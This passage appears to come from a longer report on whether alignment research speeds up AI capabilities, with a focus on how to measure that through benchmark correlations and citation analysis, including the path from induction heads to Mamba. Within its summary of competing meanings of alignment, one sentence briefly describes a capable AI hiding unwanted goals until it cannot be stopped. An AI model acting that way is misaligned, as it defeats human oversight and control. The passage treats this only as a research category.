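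BBQ is a test of bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. One of its questions mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may just reason badly.

Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Many of the capability tests in *Safetywashing* are multiple-choice, as are QuALITY and the version of TruthfulQA the paper used, so the shared format may partly explain some of its high correlations.

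The correlation between a safety benchmark and capabilities also depends on the choice of models and metric. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.71 when they gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe ones. The second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested, before they expanded the set to 20.

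Even the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are a small sample. If the true correlation were zero and the models were unrelated to one another, about a third of samples this size would give a correlation above 20 percent or below −20 percent. The uncertainty is larger than this because models from the same developer are not independent.

There may also be no single safety score to compare with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found three separate abilities. One common factor explained 47 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 77 percent.

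*PropensityBench* (2025) tests how inclined models are to act dangerously when working as agents. It reports a weak correlation, about 0.10, between safety and ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. It treats those ratings as a measure of capability, whereas *Safetywashing* had used the same site, then called LMSYS Chatbot Arena, as a benchmark for alignment.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to people's lives and allows comparisons between models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on average safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 points for capability and 0.11 for safety.

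### Competing meanings of alignment

Sorting research by purpose still requires deciding which purposes count as alignment. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three common meanings of the term. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what people want, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. Social Judiciousness concerns whether the system creates or worsens harmful social trends, such as discrimination or polarisation. Takeover Avoidance concerns whether a very capable system would pursue goals that people don't want, perhaps hiding them until nobody could stop it.

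Progress in one sense of alignment can be a setback in another. A recommender system that maximises clicks may do what its developer asked while making its users addicted or more polarised. Reducing hallucinations, or confident false statements, makes a model more reliable and may limit misinformation, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering training data, can serve several aims at once, but they see no published argument that the aims are broadly compatible.

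Task Reliability poses a particular problem for measuring spillovers because it counts greater competence as a form of alignment. A study that used this category would classify many ordinary capabilities papers as alignment research. It would then find that capabilities researchers rely heavily on "alignment" work, when they would mostly be using each other's work. Jha and colleagues place OpenAI's InstructGPT paper in this category, although some of the people who developed RLHF saw the method as groundwork for scalable oversight.

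The phrase "AI alignment" appeared around 2016 in work on avoiding an AI takeover, and academics and companies later applied it more widely. A keyword search for the phrase will therefore find a different mix of research in 2017 than in 2025, and an apparent trend in spillovers could come from the change in how the phrase is used.

Including or excluding AI ethics papers can make a comparable difference. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to classify 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Suppose capabilities papers cite each pure safety paper 4 times on average and each pure ethics paper once. A study of only the safety papers would find a mean of 4 citations and a total of 11,496. Adding the ethics papers would lower the mean to about 2.5 but raise the total to 14,455. The broader study would seem to find a smaller effect per paper and a larger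 effect overall, even though each paper's citation count was the same in both studies.

The two groups seldom work together, so they could plausibly differ this much. Roytburg and Miller built a network linking authors who had written papers together, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled at random.

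They also stress that the connection between the fields depends heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two communities, but the figure was 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from the network's overall structure. Removing the 200 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within one community to 89.7 percent, which suggests that a sample missing some prolific authors could exaggerate the divide.

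Jha and colleagues cite this study as evidence about citations, but it measured co-authorship. People can use each other's work without writing a paper together, so the study doesn't show how much knowledge flows between safety and ethics. It also didn't examine capabilities research. It excluded preprints that had not appeared at the chosen conferences, and company technical reports, where many alignment results appear.

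### Choosing labels for a study

A study can avoid forcing RLHF into one category by asking whether each paper's authors meant it to improve alignment and, separately, whether they meant it to improve capabilities. The answer to both can be yes. The study can also label each paper's topic and the meaning of alignment its authors had in mind. Roytburg and Miller also allow for overlap with a mixed category, but they assign a paper to it for matching one keyword from each list, which may reflect the paper's vocabulary more than its purpose.

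Two people should independently label a random sample of papers, without seeing citation counts, and report their agreement before a third person settles the differences. A language model can then label the rest if it does well on that sample. Its instructions should define capabilities research as carefully as alignment research and allow a paper to have both labels.

The study should also give its main results under several boundaries between alignment and capabilities. In the example of 550 papers, the researcher could mark the 50 doubtful ones and report a mean of 4.0 without them and 7.3 with them. Readers could then see how much the mean depends on those papers and which figure fits their own idea of alignment.

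If she can't identify every mislabelled paper, she can still correct the average. Let m be the measured mean, p the share of papers in the sample that are mislabelled, and c the mean for those papers. The mean for the true alignment papers is

a = (m − pc) / (1 − p)

With m = 7.27, p = 1/11 and c = 40, this gives 4.0. Estimating c is difficult because a random sample of 55 papers would include only about five mislabelled ones, and a single famous paper among them could change their average several-fold. She should therefore check all the most-cited papers by hand and sample the rest at random.

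## Counting citations between the two kinds of research

Once a study has labelled its papers, it can count how often capabilities papers cite alignment papers. The count means little without a comparison, because capabilities papers cite many papers of every kind. If they cite alignment papers 10,000 times, that may be more or less often than they would cite another set of papers of the same size, age and subject.

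Economists began counting citations because most knowledge flows leave no paper trail, as Paul Krugman complained in 1991. Patents are a partial exception because US law requires applicants to disclose earlier inventions that they know to be relevant to their claim of novelty. Applicants who hide one risk losing the patent, and those who list too many may end up with narrower rights. AI researchers face neither penalty when they write papers, so their citations are weaker evidence that they used the cited work.

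### Matched controls

Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, asked whether inventors learn more from people who work nearby. Boston patents may often cite other Boston patents simply because the whole industry settled there for other reasons. To account for this, they matched each patent that cited an earlier one with a control, a patent from about the same time and the same technology class that did not cite it. The citing patents came from the same place as the original more often than the controls did, at the level of country, state and metropolitan area.

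Suppose 20 percent of the patents that cite a group of Boston patents on X-ray detectors also come from Boston, compared with 12 percent of the control patents. The excess of 8 percentage points is the evidence for a local spillover. But if the controls are drawn from a technology class that covers all medical equipment, many of them will be for things like hospital beds, and the excess may only reflect that Boston specialises in detectors. If 19 percent of all detector patents come from Boston, using detector patents as controls would cut the excess to 1 percentage point.

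Thompson and Fox-Kean made this objection in 2005. Jaffe and colleagues had matched patents by broad three-digit classes. When Thompson and Fox-Kean used much finer six-digit subclasses, the evidence for strong spillovers within states and metropolitan areas disappeared. Henderson published a comment in reply, and later researchers have tended to try more than one kind of match. For example, *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* follows US patents from four different years for a decade each, and chooses the controls using several measures of technological closeness.

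The same problem arises with AI papers. Much alignment research concerns language models, which many capabilities researchers also study. An alignment paper might therefore get more citations from them than the average machine learning paper does, just because of its topic. A study can deal with this by pairing each alignment paper with a non-alignment paper on the same topic, from the same month and a similar venue, and comparing how many citations the two receive from capabilities papers.

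### From reference lists to a ratio

Free databases such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex supply the reference lists, but they have gaps. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) searched Semantic Scholar for the titles of all 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The search found matches for 98.8 percent of the 2017 papers but only 70.9 percent of the 2025 papers. Most of the missing papers were recent or were rejected submissions that their authors had never posted elsewhere. Alignment researchers also publish on forums and company blogs, which these databases may not cover, so a study should report how many works with each label it could not find.

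The next step is to merge different versions of the same paper. Suppose a preprint has 60 citations and the conference version has 40. A study that keeps only the conference version loses most of the citations, while one that treats the versions as separate papers records two works with a mean of 50. A study should combine the versions, count a citing paper once even if it cites both, and use the earlier version's date. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* that OpenAlex counts versions separately, so it may understate citations to famous papers. They expect this to have little effect on comparisons between fields. The effect could be larger here if alignment researchers are more likely than others to leave their work as preprints.

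Age matters because a paper can cite only what already exists, and a new paper has had little time to attract citations. Li and colleagues found that, among papers that reached 25 citations, the average time to do so fell from about 1,150 days in the early 2000s to about 700 in the early 2020s. Because of this change, the study should compare papers from the same year as well as count citations over a fixed period after publication.

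With these corrections made, it can calculate an observed-to-expected ratio, which divides the citations from one field to another by the number expected if citations ignored field. Suppose alignment papers make up 4 percent of the papers available to cite, and capabilities papers make 200,000 references, of which 10,000 are to alignment papers. The expected number is 4 percent of 200,000, or 8,000, so the ratio is

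10,000 / 8,000 = 1.25

Capabilities papers appear to cite alignment papers 25 percent more than they would if they chose references without regard to field. The age of the cited papers may explain part of this. Suppose a third of the available papers are old, and 2 percent of those are about alignment, compared with 5 percent of the newer ones. The overall share is still 4 percent. But if capabilities papers make 40,000 references to old papers and 160,000 to newer ones, the expected number of citations to alignment papers rises to 800 + 8,000 = 8,800, and the ratio of actual to expected citations falls from 1.25 to 1.14. If control papers matched on both age and topic receive 9,500 citations from the same capabilities papers, the ratio falls again, to about 1.05.

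Other choices of baseline can move the result further. Li and colleagues calculate the expected number of citations from field i to field j as

E = (Nᵢ / N) × (Nⱼ / N) × C

where Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of papers in the two fields, N is the total number of papers and C is the total number of citations. This assumes that papers in every field have equally long reference lists. If capabilities papers make up half of all papers but supply 200,000 of 320,000 references, the formula gives an expected number of only 6,400. A different baseline would use alignment's share of all citations instead of its share of papers. If alignment papers receive 6 percent of the 320,000 citations, partly because they often cite one another, the expected number is 12,000.

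| Basis of the expected number | Expected citations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Paper counts in both fields, as in Li and colleagues | 6,400 | 1.56 |
| Alignment's share of available papers | 8,000 | 1.25 |
| The same share, adjusted for age | 8,800 | 1.14 |
| Matched control papers | 9,500 | 1.05 |
| Alignment's share of all citations | 12,000 | 0.83 |

All five ratios are calculated from the same 10,000 citations. The last one is below 1 because other researchers cite alignment papers even more readily than capabilities researchers do. This does not show whether capabilities researchers use alignment papers.

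The total is also sensitive to individual papers. Suppose one RLHF paper has 1,500 of the 10,000 citations, and its control has 100. Without that pair, alignment papers have 8,500 citations and the controls have 9,400, so the ratio drops from 1.05 to 0.90. To show this uncertainty, the researcher can draw many random samples of matched pairs and recalculate the ratio for each. Treating every citation as an independent observation would make the result look far more precise than it is.

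### What the ratio means

There can be spillover even when the ratio is 1. In the example, capabilities researchers made 10,000 references to alignment research, and the ratio only compares this number with their references to the control papers. If the controls are capabilities papers, a ratio of 1.05 would suggest that alignment papers are about as useful to capabilities researchers as capabilities papers are, which would be a very large spillover. If the controls come from research with little bearing on capabilities, the same ratio would suggest a small one.

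Capabilities papers are probably the most informative controls for this question. A ratio of 0.2 would then mean that alignment papers receive a fifth as many citations from capabilities papers as comparable capabilities papers do. This resembles the AI Futures Project's assumption that safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as capabilities compute does, but the ratio for citations per paper could be very different from the ratio for progress per unit of compute.

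Thompson and Fox-Kean's objection is a reason to match papers closely, but a match can be too close. If a study compares an early RLHF paper with other papers about training models on human preferences, some of those other papers may exist only because RLHF succeeded. Capabilities researchers who cite them are still benefiting from the original research, but the study would count those citations as background. It is safer to match on topics as they stood before the alignment paper appeared, and to report results for both a broad match and a narrow one.

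### Clean and dirty technologies

The closest precedent comes from climate policy. In *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies*, Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (2013) asked whether inventions such as electric cars and wind turbines produce more knowledge spillovers than the fossil-fuel technologies they could replace. They used data on more than a million inventions from 1950 to 2005 and about three million citations. They counted an invention only once if it was patented in several countries, much as an AI study would merge a preprint with its published version. They left out inventors' citations to their own patents.

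The clean patents had an average age of 15 years, compared with 28 for the dirty ones, so a simple comparison of totals would be unfair. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues instead estimated a model of the form

citations = exp(β × clean + controls)

where "clean" is 1 for a clean invention and 0 for a dirty one. The controls restrict the comparison to patents from the same sector, patent office and year. They also allow for the number of earlier patents in the field and for signs of quality, such as how many countries the inventor sought protection in.

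Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimated β at 0.426, which they report as 43 percent more citations for clean inventions. Strictly, the model implies a factor of e^0.426, or about 53 percent more. Reading the coefficient as a percentage works well when it is small, but badly understates the difference for lighting, where the coefficient is large.

| Sector | Mean citations, clean | Mean citations, dirty | β | Difference implied by β |
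|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.74 | 1.83 | 0.485 | 62% |
| Cars | 4.22 | 3.20 | 0.350 | 42% |
| Fuel | 2.51 | 4.05 | 0.229 | 26% |
| Lighting | 3.51 | 1.39 | 1.596 | 393% |
| All four | 3.36 | 2.29 | 0.426 | 53% |

In the fuel sector, dirty inventions had more citations on average, but clean ones had more after controlling for patent age and origin. The lighting estimate deserves less weight because it is based on 61,605 clean inventions and only 209 dirty ones.

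The citation advantage of clean patents may be partly due to their fields being new. Clean patents looked more like those in information technology and other emerging fields than like the dirty patents in their own sectors. Alignment is also a young field, so a study should include other young topics in machine learning among its controls.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also separated "grey" inventions, which make dirty technologies more efficient, from the other dirty ones. In the car sector, clean inventions received about 14 percent more citations than grey ones, and grey ones received about 36 percent more than the remaining dirty ones. Papers meant to advance both alignment and capabilities could form a similar middle group.

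### When the wrong field benefits

The clean and dirty study counts citations from all sources because it aims to find out which research deserves a larger subsidy. If a clean invention helps the makers of petrol engines, that spillover still adds to the case for subsidising clean research. The concern with alignment research is that it may help one particular field, capabilities, so a study of it has to count citations from capabilities papers separately.

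Total citations and citations from capabilities papers can rank the two kinds of research differently. Suppose alignment papers receive 12 citations each, 9 from other alignment papers and 3 from capabilities papers, while comparable capabilities papers receive 10 each, 8 from other capabilities papers. Alignment papers have the higher total, but capabilities researchers cite them less than half as often as they cite papers in their own field.

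In an unfinished later draft with the same title, Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (2017) planned to report citations between clean and dirty technologies, but the column is blank. They did find that clean inventions received about 58 percent more citations than dirty ones from patents in their own technology class, but only about 28 percent more from patents in other classes. An advantage in total citations can therefore be a poor guide to how much knowledge reaches a different field.

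Economists remove self-citations because a firm's use of its own research is not a spillover. Such use can still speed up capabilities, so a study of net acceleration should include citations within an organisation and report them separately.

### Indirect citations

A capabilities researcher who uses RLHF may cite InstructGPT but not the 2017 research behind it. A count of direct citations would then miss the earlier work's contribution. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues had the same problem with patents, and first addressed it by counting the citations received by the patents that cited each invention. Patents citing clean inventions received about a third more citations than patents citing dirty ones.

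This comparison excluded every patent that cited both kinds of invention. That would be a mistake in a study of alignment research. Almost every capabilities paper that cites alignment research also cites capabilities research, so excluding papers that cite both would remove nearly all the citations the study is meant to count.

To follow longer chains, they adapted PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. In their version, PatentRank, the rank of patent i is

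r(i) = α/N + (1 − α) × Σ r(j)/B(j)

The sum covers every patent j that cites i, B(j) is the number of patents that j cites, and N is the total number of patents. The constant α, between 0 and 1, gives every patent a small minimum rank. A patent ranks highly if other highly ranked patents cite it, especially if they cite little else. Dividing by B(j) also helps correct for fields where long reference lists are common. Clean inventions had higher ranks in all four sectors.

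PatentRank shows how influential a patent is, but not which field it influences. The 2017 draft contains a more flexible version that could show this:

S(i) = Σ (g/B(j)) × (V(j) + S(j))

S(i) is the spillover value of invention i, V(j) is the value of a later invention j in its own right, and g is the share of an invention's value that comes from earlier work. In one variant, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues gave a value V only to inventions with patents in the United States, Europe and Japan. A study of alignment could set V to 1 for capabilities papers and 0 for all others. S would then measure how much each alignment paper contributed to capabilities research, directly or through a chain of other papers.

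Suppose a capabilities paper cites 20 papers, including an alignment paper that cites 10 others. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues set g at 0.14, so the alignment paper gets 0.14/20 = 0.007 units of credit, and each paper it cites gets 0.14/10 of that, or about 0.0001. If g were 1, the amounts would be 0.05 and 0.005. An indirect link is therefore worth a tenth of a direct one when g is 1, but about a seventieth when g is 0.14. The value of 0.14 came from research on patents and may not suit AI papers, so a study should show its results for several values of g.

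### Citation studies of AI research

Several studies have applied methods like these to AI papers, but none directly measures the flow from alignment to capabilities research. The closest is *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether research on "interpretability and analysis" influences the rest of language processing. It covers papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences in the field, along with the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, for a total of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. Both conferences have had a separate track for interpretability and analysis since 2020.

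Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers appeared to come from other tracks. For papers from outside the two conferences, Mosbach and colleagues used a classifier to guess the track from the title and abstract. In a check on 556 papers, it recognised only 42 percent of the interpretability and analysis papers, though it never put another paper in that group by mistake. They think this makes their results conservative, but it could inflate the share of citations from other tracks, because a citation from an unrecognised interpretability paper is counted as coming from another track.

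They therefore repeated the count using only conference papers whose track they knew. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability and analysis papers, 846 (37.1 percent) came from the same track and the other 62.9 percent came from other tracks. Interpretability and analysis papers received 11.2 percent of the references in the large language model track, but only 1.3 percent of those in the sentiment analysis track, which covers detecting opinions and emotions in text.

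Interpretability and analysis papers made up about 7 percent of the papers with known tracks. That implies observed-to-expected ratios of roughly 1.6 for large language models and 0.2 for sentiment analysis. These ratios don't adjust for when papers were published, and sentiment analysis papers from 2018 could not have cited most of the interpretability papers in the collection. The higher ratio is also based on only 723 references.

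The interpretability and analysis track's large share of citations from outside was not unusual, since other tracks had similar shares, but its papers tended to have more citations overall. Mosbach and colleagues measured this with the Citation Success Index, the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. A random interpretability and analysis paper from 2023 had a 57.1 percent chance of having more citations than a random one on machine translation. A few famous papers have little effect on this measure, so it would be useful alongside the ratio of totals in a study of alignment.

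The category includes any paper that mainly tries to understand how language systems behave or work, including studies of their limitations and robustness, and most of its papers were not written as alignment research. It leaves out much of the interpretability research that alignment researchers have published at machine learning conferences, on the Alignment Forum and on Anthropic's blog. Some of the citing papers are not capabilities research either, since the other tracks include ethics and social science. The 62.9 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of citations of alignment research that come from capabilities researchers. Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed researchers and read hundreds of papers for signs of influence, which is better evidence of whether anyone used the work.

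Li and colleagues measured citations between five subfields of AI, using 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. Computer vision papers cited their own subfield 5.3 times as often as expected. They cited machine learning papers 1.1 times as often as expected, the only ratio between different subfields that was clearly above 1. Machine learning papers cited each of the other subfields at most 0.3 times as often as expected.

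The ratios also changed over time. From the earliest period to the latest, the ratio from vision to machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3, and the ratio from language processing to machine learning rose from 0.6 to 1.1. A single ratio for the whole history of alignment research could miss a similar change, such as one after the release of ChatGPT.

A ratio of 1.25 from capabilities to alignment papers would be high by the standards of these subfields. But the comparison is loose, because alignment is not a separate subject the way vision is. Alignment papers often appear at the same conferences as capabilities papers and study the same models, so we should expect more citations between them.

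Huang studied citations between 113 topics within ICLR. The study called a paper a "topic bridge" if its topic had many citations to or from other topics and the paper's own influence reached at least two topics within two years. After a bridge paper appeared, citations between its topic and others rose by an average factor of 11.52. The median factor was 4.36, and the average number of citations per year rose from 242 to 849, a factor of 3.5. The average factor is probably higher because some topics started with very few such citations. ICLR also grew from 489 submissions in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, so citations between topics would have risen even without the bridge papers.

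Huang did use matched controls for another group, "topic initiators". The share of ICLR papers on the initiators' topics grew 7.55 times as much as the share on the controls' topics. Matching on citation counts, acceptance and year reduced this to 6.31. But Huang had defined an initiator as a paper whose topic at least doubled its share afterwards, so a large difference was almost guaranteed. A study of spillovers would make the same mistake if it chose alignment papers because capabilities researchers had taken them up, then compared their citations with those of ordinary papers.

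Huang sorted papers into topics by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. An RLHF paper written to make models more honest and one written to make them better at programming could easily end up in the same topic, and then a citation from one to the other would not count as crossing between fields.

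## Checking whether cited work was used: the case of interpretability

Citation counts can misrepresent use in two ways. A researcher may cite a paper she never relied on, perhaps because a reviewer asked her to, or rely on an idea without citing its source, perhaps because a colleague explained it to her. In *Lens or Prism?*, Roach and Cohen (2012) call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission, and look for both in patents.

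### What patent citations miss

Roach and Cohen studied how much companies learn from public research (work done at places such as universities and government laboratories). They matched patents filed by 676 industrial laboratories between 1991 and 1993 with a survey in which each laboratory's manager estimated the share of projects that had used public research. Managers can misremember, but lawyers and patent examiners don't edit their survey answers.

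The two measures agreed well across industries, with a correlation of 0.87 between managers' reported use of public research and the share of patents that cited it. But among individual firms, the correlation between the survey and various citation measures was at most 0.23, or 0.16 after controlling for industry. Citations could show that biotechnology companies relied heavily on public research, but were a poor guide to which of them relied on it most.

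Citations missed much of what companies learned through consulting and joint projects with academics. They also missed research that helped a company finish a project it had already started. A patent describes what is new about a product and may leave out the methods engineers used to develop it. Citations also didn't reflect the public research that companies used in their own basic research, probably because basic research seldom leads to a patent.

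Some differences in citations had little to do with how much laboratories learned from public research. Laboratories that cited more earlier work of other kinds also cited more public research, although their managers did not report using more of it. An increase of one standard deviation in this general citing habit went with 70.5 percent more citations to scientific papers and similar documents from public institutions. Laboratories that relied on secrecy to protect their inventions cited less public research. Those with more PhD scientists cited much more, either because academics learn to cite generously or because PhD scientists are better at recognising where their ideas came from.

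In simplified notation, Roach and Cohen's model is

k = aX + bZ

c = aX + gP + noise

where k is the actual knowledge flow and c is the flow as measured by citations. X is the learning that citations record, Z is the learning they miss, and P stands for citing habits and legal strategy. If an economist uses c to estimate how much public research helps companies innovate, random noise alone will usually make the estimate too low, because it blurs the difference between heavy and light users. Leaving out Z means that part of the benefit is missing as well.

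To see how much this might matter, Roach and Cohen estimated each laboratory's innovative performance from its citations and from the part of its manager's survey answer that citations did not predict. The two had roughly equal effects, so citations alone might understate the influence of public research by about half. Roach and Cohen call this analysis illustrative, and it does not justify doubling a count of AI citations, because AI researchers have different reasons to cite and may omit more or less.

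Patent examiners also add citations, sometimes to patents that the inventor may never have seen. Earlier studies, which Roach and Cohen summarise, found that examiners insert more than 40 percent of references to other patents, but fewer than 10 percent of references to journal articles and other documents. But when Roach and Cohen removed examiners' citations from a later sample of 351 laboratories, the remaining patent citations agreed with the survey no better than before. Reviewers of AI papers can also ask for extra references, and citation databases do not record which ones they requested.

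### How to read a citation

Researchers studying alignment research can reduce these errors by reading a sample of the citations they have counted. They should start by sorting the citations by purpose.

| Purpose | Example | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The authors mention RLHF in a history of chatbots | Very weak |
| Comparison | The authors test a new training method against RLHF | Weak, though RLHF may have set the standard to beat |
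| Motivation | The authors look for a cheaper source of rewards because RLHF needs so many human judgements | Moderate, if the problem shaped what they built |
| Method | The authors use RLHF to train a programming model | Strong |

Even a method citation does not show that the result depended on the cited work. The full procedure would be:

1. Draw a random sample of citations from capabilities papers to alignment papers, and another from the same capabilities papers to the matched controls.
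2. Read the passage around each citation and label its purpose. One paper may cite another for several purposes.
3. For motivation and method citations, ask whether the result needed the cited work. Look for an older source of the same idea, and for an experiment that removes the borrowed part and measures what is lost.
4. Have two people do this independently, as when labelling the papers.
5. Ask the citing authors when they first read the work and what they would have tried without it. Do this before showing them the labels, which might influence their answers.

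Suppose 50 of 200 sampled citations to alignment papers are for motivation or method, and in 8 of those (4 percent of the sample) the citing paper's result depended on the cited work. If the figure for the control papers is 12 percent, alignment papers could be cited as often as the controls but have only a third of the influence on results. The interviews in the last step may also reveal uses that were never cited, including those in unpublished work inside companies.

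### What language researchers report

Mosbach and colleagues carried out parts of this procedure alongside their citation count. They surveyed 138 people who work on language processing, 61 percent of whom did not work on interpretability and analysis. Of these outsiders, 60 percent said such research had given them ideas for their own, and 65 percent said it had changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. Only 9 of the 138 said it did not affect their work.

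Most respondents thought that progress in language processing between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without interpretability and analysis, but not impossible. This question comes close to measuring net acceleration, though respondents didn't have to estimate how much slower progress would have been. Those who worked on interpretability and analysis, or read a lot of it, gave it less credit than others did. They may have been thinking of the average paper, and the others of a few famous ones.

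Respondents also considered this research less important in the area closest to capabilities, engineering large language models. There, 31 percent called it unimportant, the highest share for any of the five subfields they were asked about. By comparison, 72 percent called it very important for work on bias and 63 percent for work on reasoning. The sample leaned towards academia, with 41.3 percent PhD students and only one respondent working in industry outside research.

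Mosbach and colleagues also examined 556 papers from the citation graph. The largest group was 456 papers from outside interpretability and analysis that Semantic Scholar had automatically labelled as "highly influenced" by one of that field's ten most-cited papers. Two people identified themes in the titles and abstracts, and agreed more than 90 percent of the time. Over a third of the 456 papers proposed a new method.

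This is good evidence that some researchers build on such work, but it does not show that a third of all citing papers use it to build something, because the sample included only papers already labeled "highly influenced". Some of the new methods reduce bias and may do nothing for capabilities. Readers can also rarely tell from an abstract whether the authors needed an earlier finding. Among the 50 most-cited papers from outside the subfield, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability and analysis paper, and Mosbach and colleagues conclude that this research probably did not drive the most influential work.

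They found that other papers cite influential interpretability and analysis work mostly as background. But Semantic Scholar sorts citations only into background, methods and results. It has no category for motivation, so it could label a citation as background even if the cited finding led someone to design a new architecture. Finding such cases requires reading the papers.

### Induction heads and the first new designs

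The best-known example begins with induction heads. Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words). Components called attention heads pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a text has mentioned Harry Potter and the word "Harry" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next.

This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information to each token about the one before it, so "Potter" is marked as having followed "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, the induction head finds the marked "Potter" and raises the probability that it comes next. This also works for two made-up words, because the model does not need to have seen the pair in training.

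Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might explain most of in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They studied 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads formed just as in-context learning improved sharply. Disabling these heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. The researchers, all at Anthropic, presented the work as a step towards understanding models well enough to make them safe, so it counts as alignment research by its stated aim.

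Designers of new architectures were interested for another reason. Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model avoids this by carrying forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. In 2022 these models did well on audio but lagged behind transformers on language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two artificial tasks to find out why. In the induction head task, a model sees a string of symbols that includes a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to produce the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees several pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", and then has to give the number paired with one of the letters. Fu and colleagues cited Olsson and colleagues for the claim that abilities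 like these account for most in-context learning, but took associative recall from a 2016 paper on neural network memory.

Existing state space models did badly on both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably retrieve what came after a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They designed a layer called H3 to do both. One part holds recent tokens, another stores information for longer, and multiplying their outputs with the current input makes comparisons possible. The multiplication came from linear attention, an older approximation to attention that uses less compute.

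The table gives accuracy on the two tasks for small two-layer models. The last column gives the perplexity of larger models on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
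| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers outperformed the transformer. The paper's other main contribution, a faster algorithm for running state space models on GPUs, was unrelated to interpretability.

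In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3. They chose their design partly by using recall and induction tasks that they described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. They added harder versions of these tasks, with larger vocabularies and much longer sequences. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less computation.

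### What Mamba used

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) relied on induction heads less directly. Gu and Dao motivated their architecture with two tasks: the induction head task and selective copying, in which a model has to remember certain tokens and ignore the filler between them. Selective copying was a variation on a much older copying task, and other researchers had already introduced it in 2019 under a different name.

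Both tasks expose the same weakness. A state space model updates its summary h with each new token x:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

In the earlier models, A and B were the same at every step, so a token's content could not affect whether it was stored. Mamba calculates A and B from the token. When A is close to 1 and B is close to 0, the summary barely changes. When A is close to 0 and B is large, the new token replaces most of the old summary.

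With this change, a basic state space model's accuracy on selective copying rose from 18.3 to 97.0 percent. On the induction head task, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and kept perfect accuracy on sequences of about a million. No other model generalized beyond twice its training length, although memory limits prevented Gu and Dao from testing attention beyond 16,384 tokens. But the task requires the model to remember very little. Mamba's summary has a fixed size, so it cannot reproduce an arbitrarily long passage word for word.

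Gu and Dao acknowledge that earlier researchers had tried special cases of this selection mechanism. The main obstacle had been speed, because a model whose A and B change at every step cannot use the fast convolutions that made state space models practical to train. Gu and Dao got around this with an algorithm that avoids slow transfers between different kinds of memory on a graphics chip, and interpretability research contributed nothing to that algorithm.

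### A better test of recall

H3 and Hyena had passed the simple recall tests, but when Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models on the same data for *Zoology*, both still did worse than transformers on ordinary text. On average, 82 percent of the gap came from tokens, such as the second half of an unusual name, that a model could predict by remembering a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. These were only 6.4 percent of all tokens.

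They calculated this share as

share = p × (difference in loss on recall tokens) / (difference in loss on all tokens)

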